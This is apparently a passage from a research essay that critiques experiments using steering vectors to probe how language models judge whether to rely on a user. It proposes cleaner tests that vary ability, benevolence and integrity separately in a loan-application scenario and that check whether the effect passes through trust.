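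Successful steering also doesn't show that a model normally uses the same direction. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method can adjust more than 130,000 numbers to produce the desired replies, so it could produce them in a way the model normally doesn't. Lasnier and colleagues could test this by measuring activations along the direction without steering. If the model normally uses the direction, these activations should be higher for reliable users than for unreliable ones, and they should predict which claims the model accepts.

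There is some evidence that the vectors reflect more than the wording of the training conversations. Lasnier and colleagues translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French and trained new vectors on Qwen3.5-9B in each language. Cosine similarities between the vectors for the four languages, including the original, were 0.56 to 0.64. The vectors therefore share part of their direction across languages, although that part could include a general style of cautious writing.

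### Changing one quality at a time

None of these experiments alters ability, benevolence and integrity separately, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Lasnier and colleagues wrote conversations for each quality but trained their vectors on all of them together. They could use the same data to train a separate set of vectors for each quality. If vectors trained only on ability worked equally well on conversations about integrity, the model would probably be using one general estimate of whether to rely on the user.

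The conversations would need some changes first, because several do not match their labels. In one benevolence scenario, a user plans to drive home through the night after a long shift. The danger is mainly to the user, so the scenario raises doubt about the user's judgement rather than their good will towards others. In an integrity scenario, the user misremembers a figure and offers another from memory, which shows poor memory rather than dishonesty.

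A cleaner experiment would use the loan application, with pairs of descriptions that differ only in the baker's skill, her concern for the lender or her honesty. Researchers would build a vector from each set of pairs and remove what all three vectors share, which might be only a favourable tone. Steering with the honesty vector should raise the model's rating of the baker's honesty more than its rating of her skill. It should also increase the amount the model lends, but by much less when the bank collects every repayment automatically.

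The framework also claims that these perceptions affect the loan through trust. To test this, researchers could steer with the honesty vector while holding the activations along a separately measured trust direction at their original values. Suppose the honesty vector normally raises the loan by $10,000, but raises it by only $3,000 when those activations are held fixed. About $7,000 of the effect would then come through trust. If the loan still rose by the full $10,000, the honesty vector would be affecting the decision without changing trust along that direction, and the model would not be following the 1995 framework's path from perception to trust to action.
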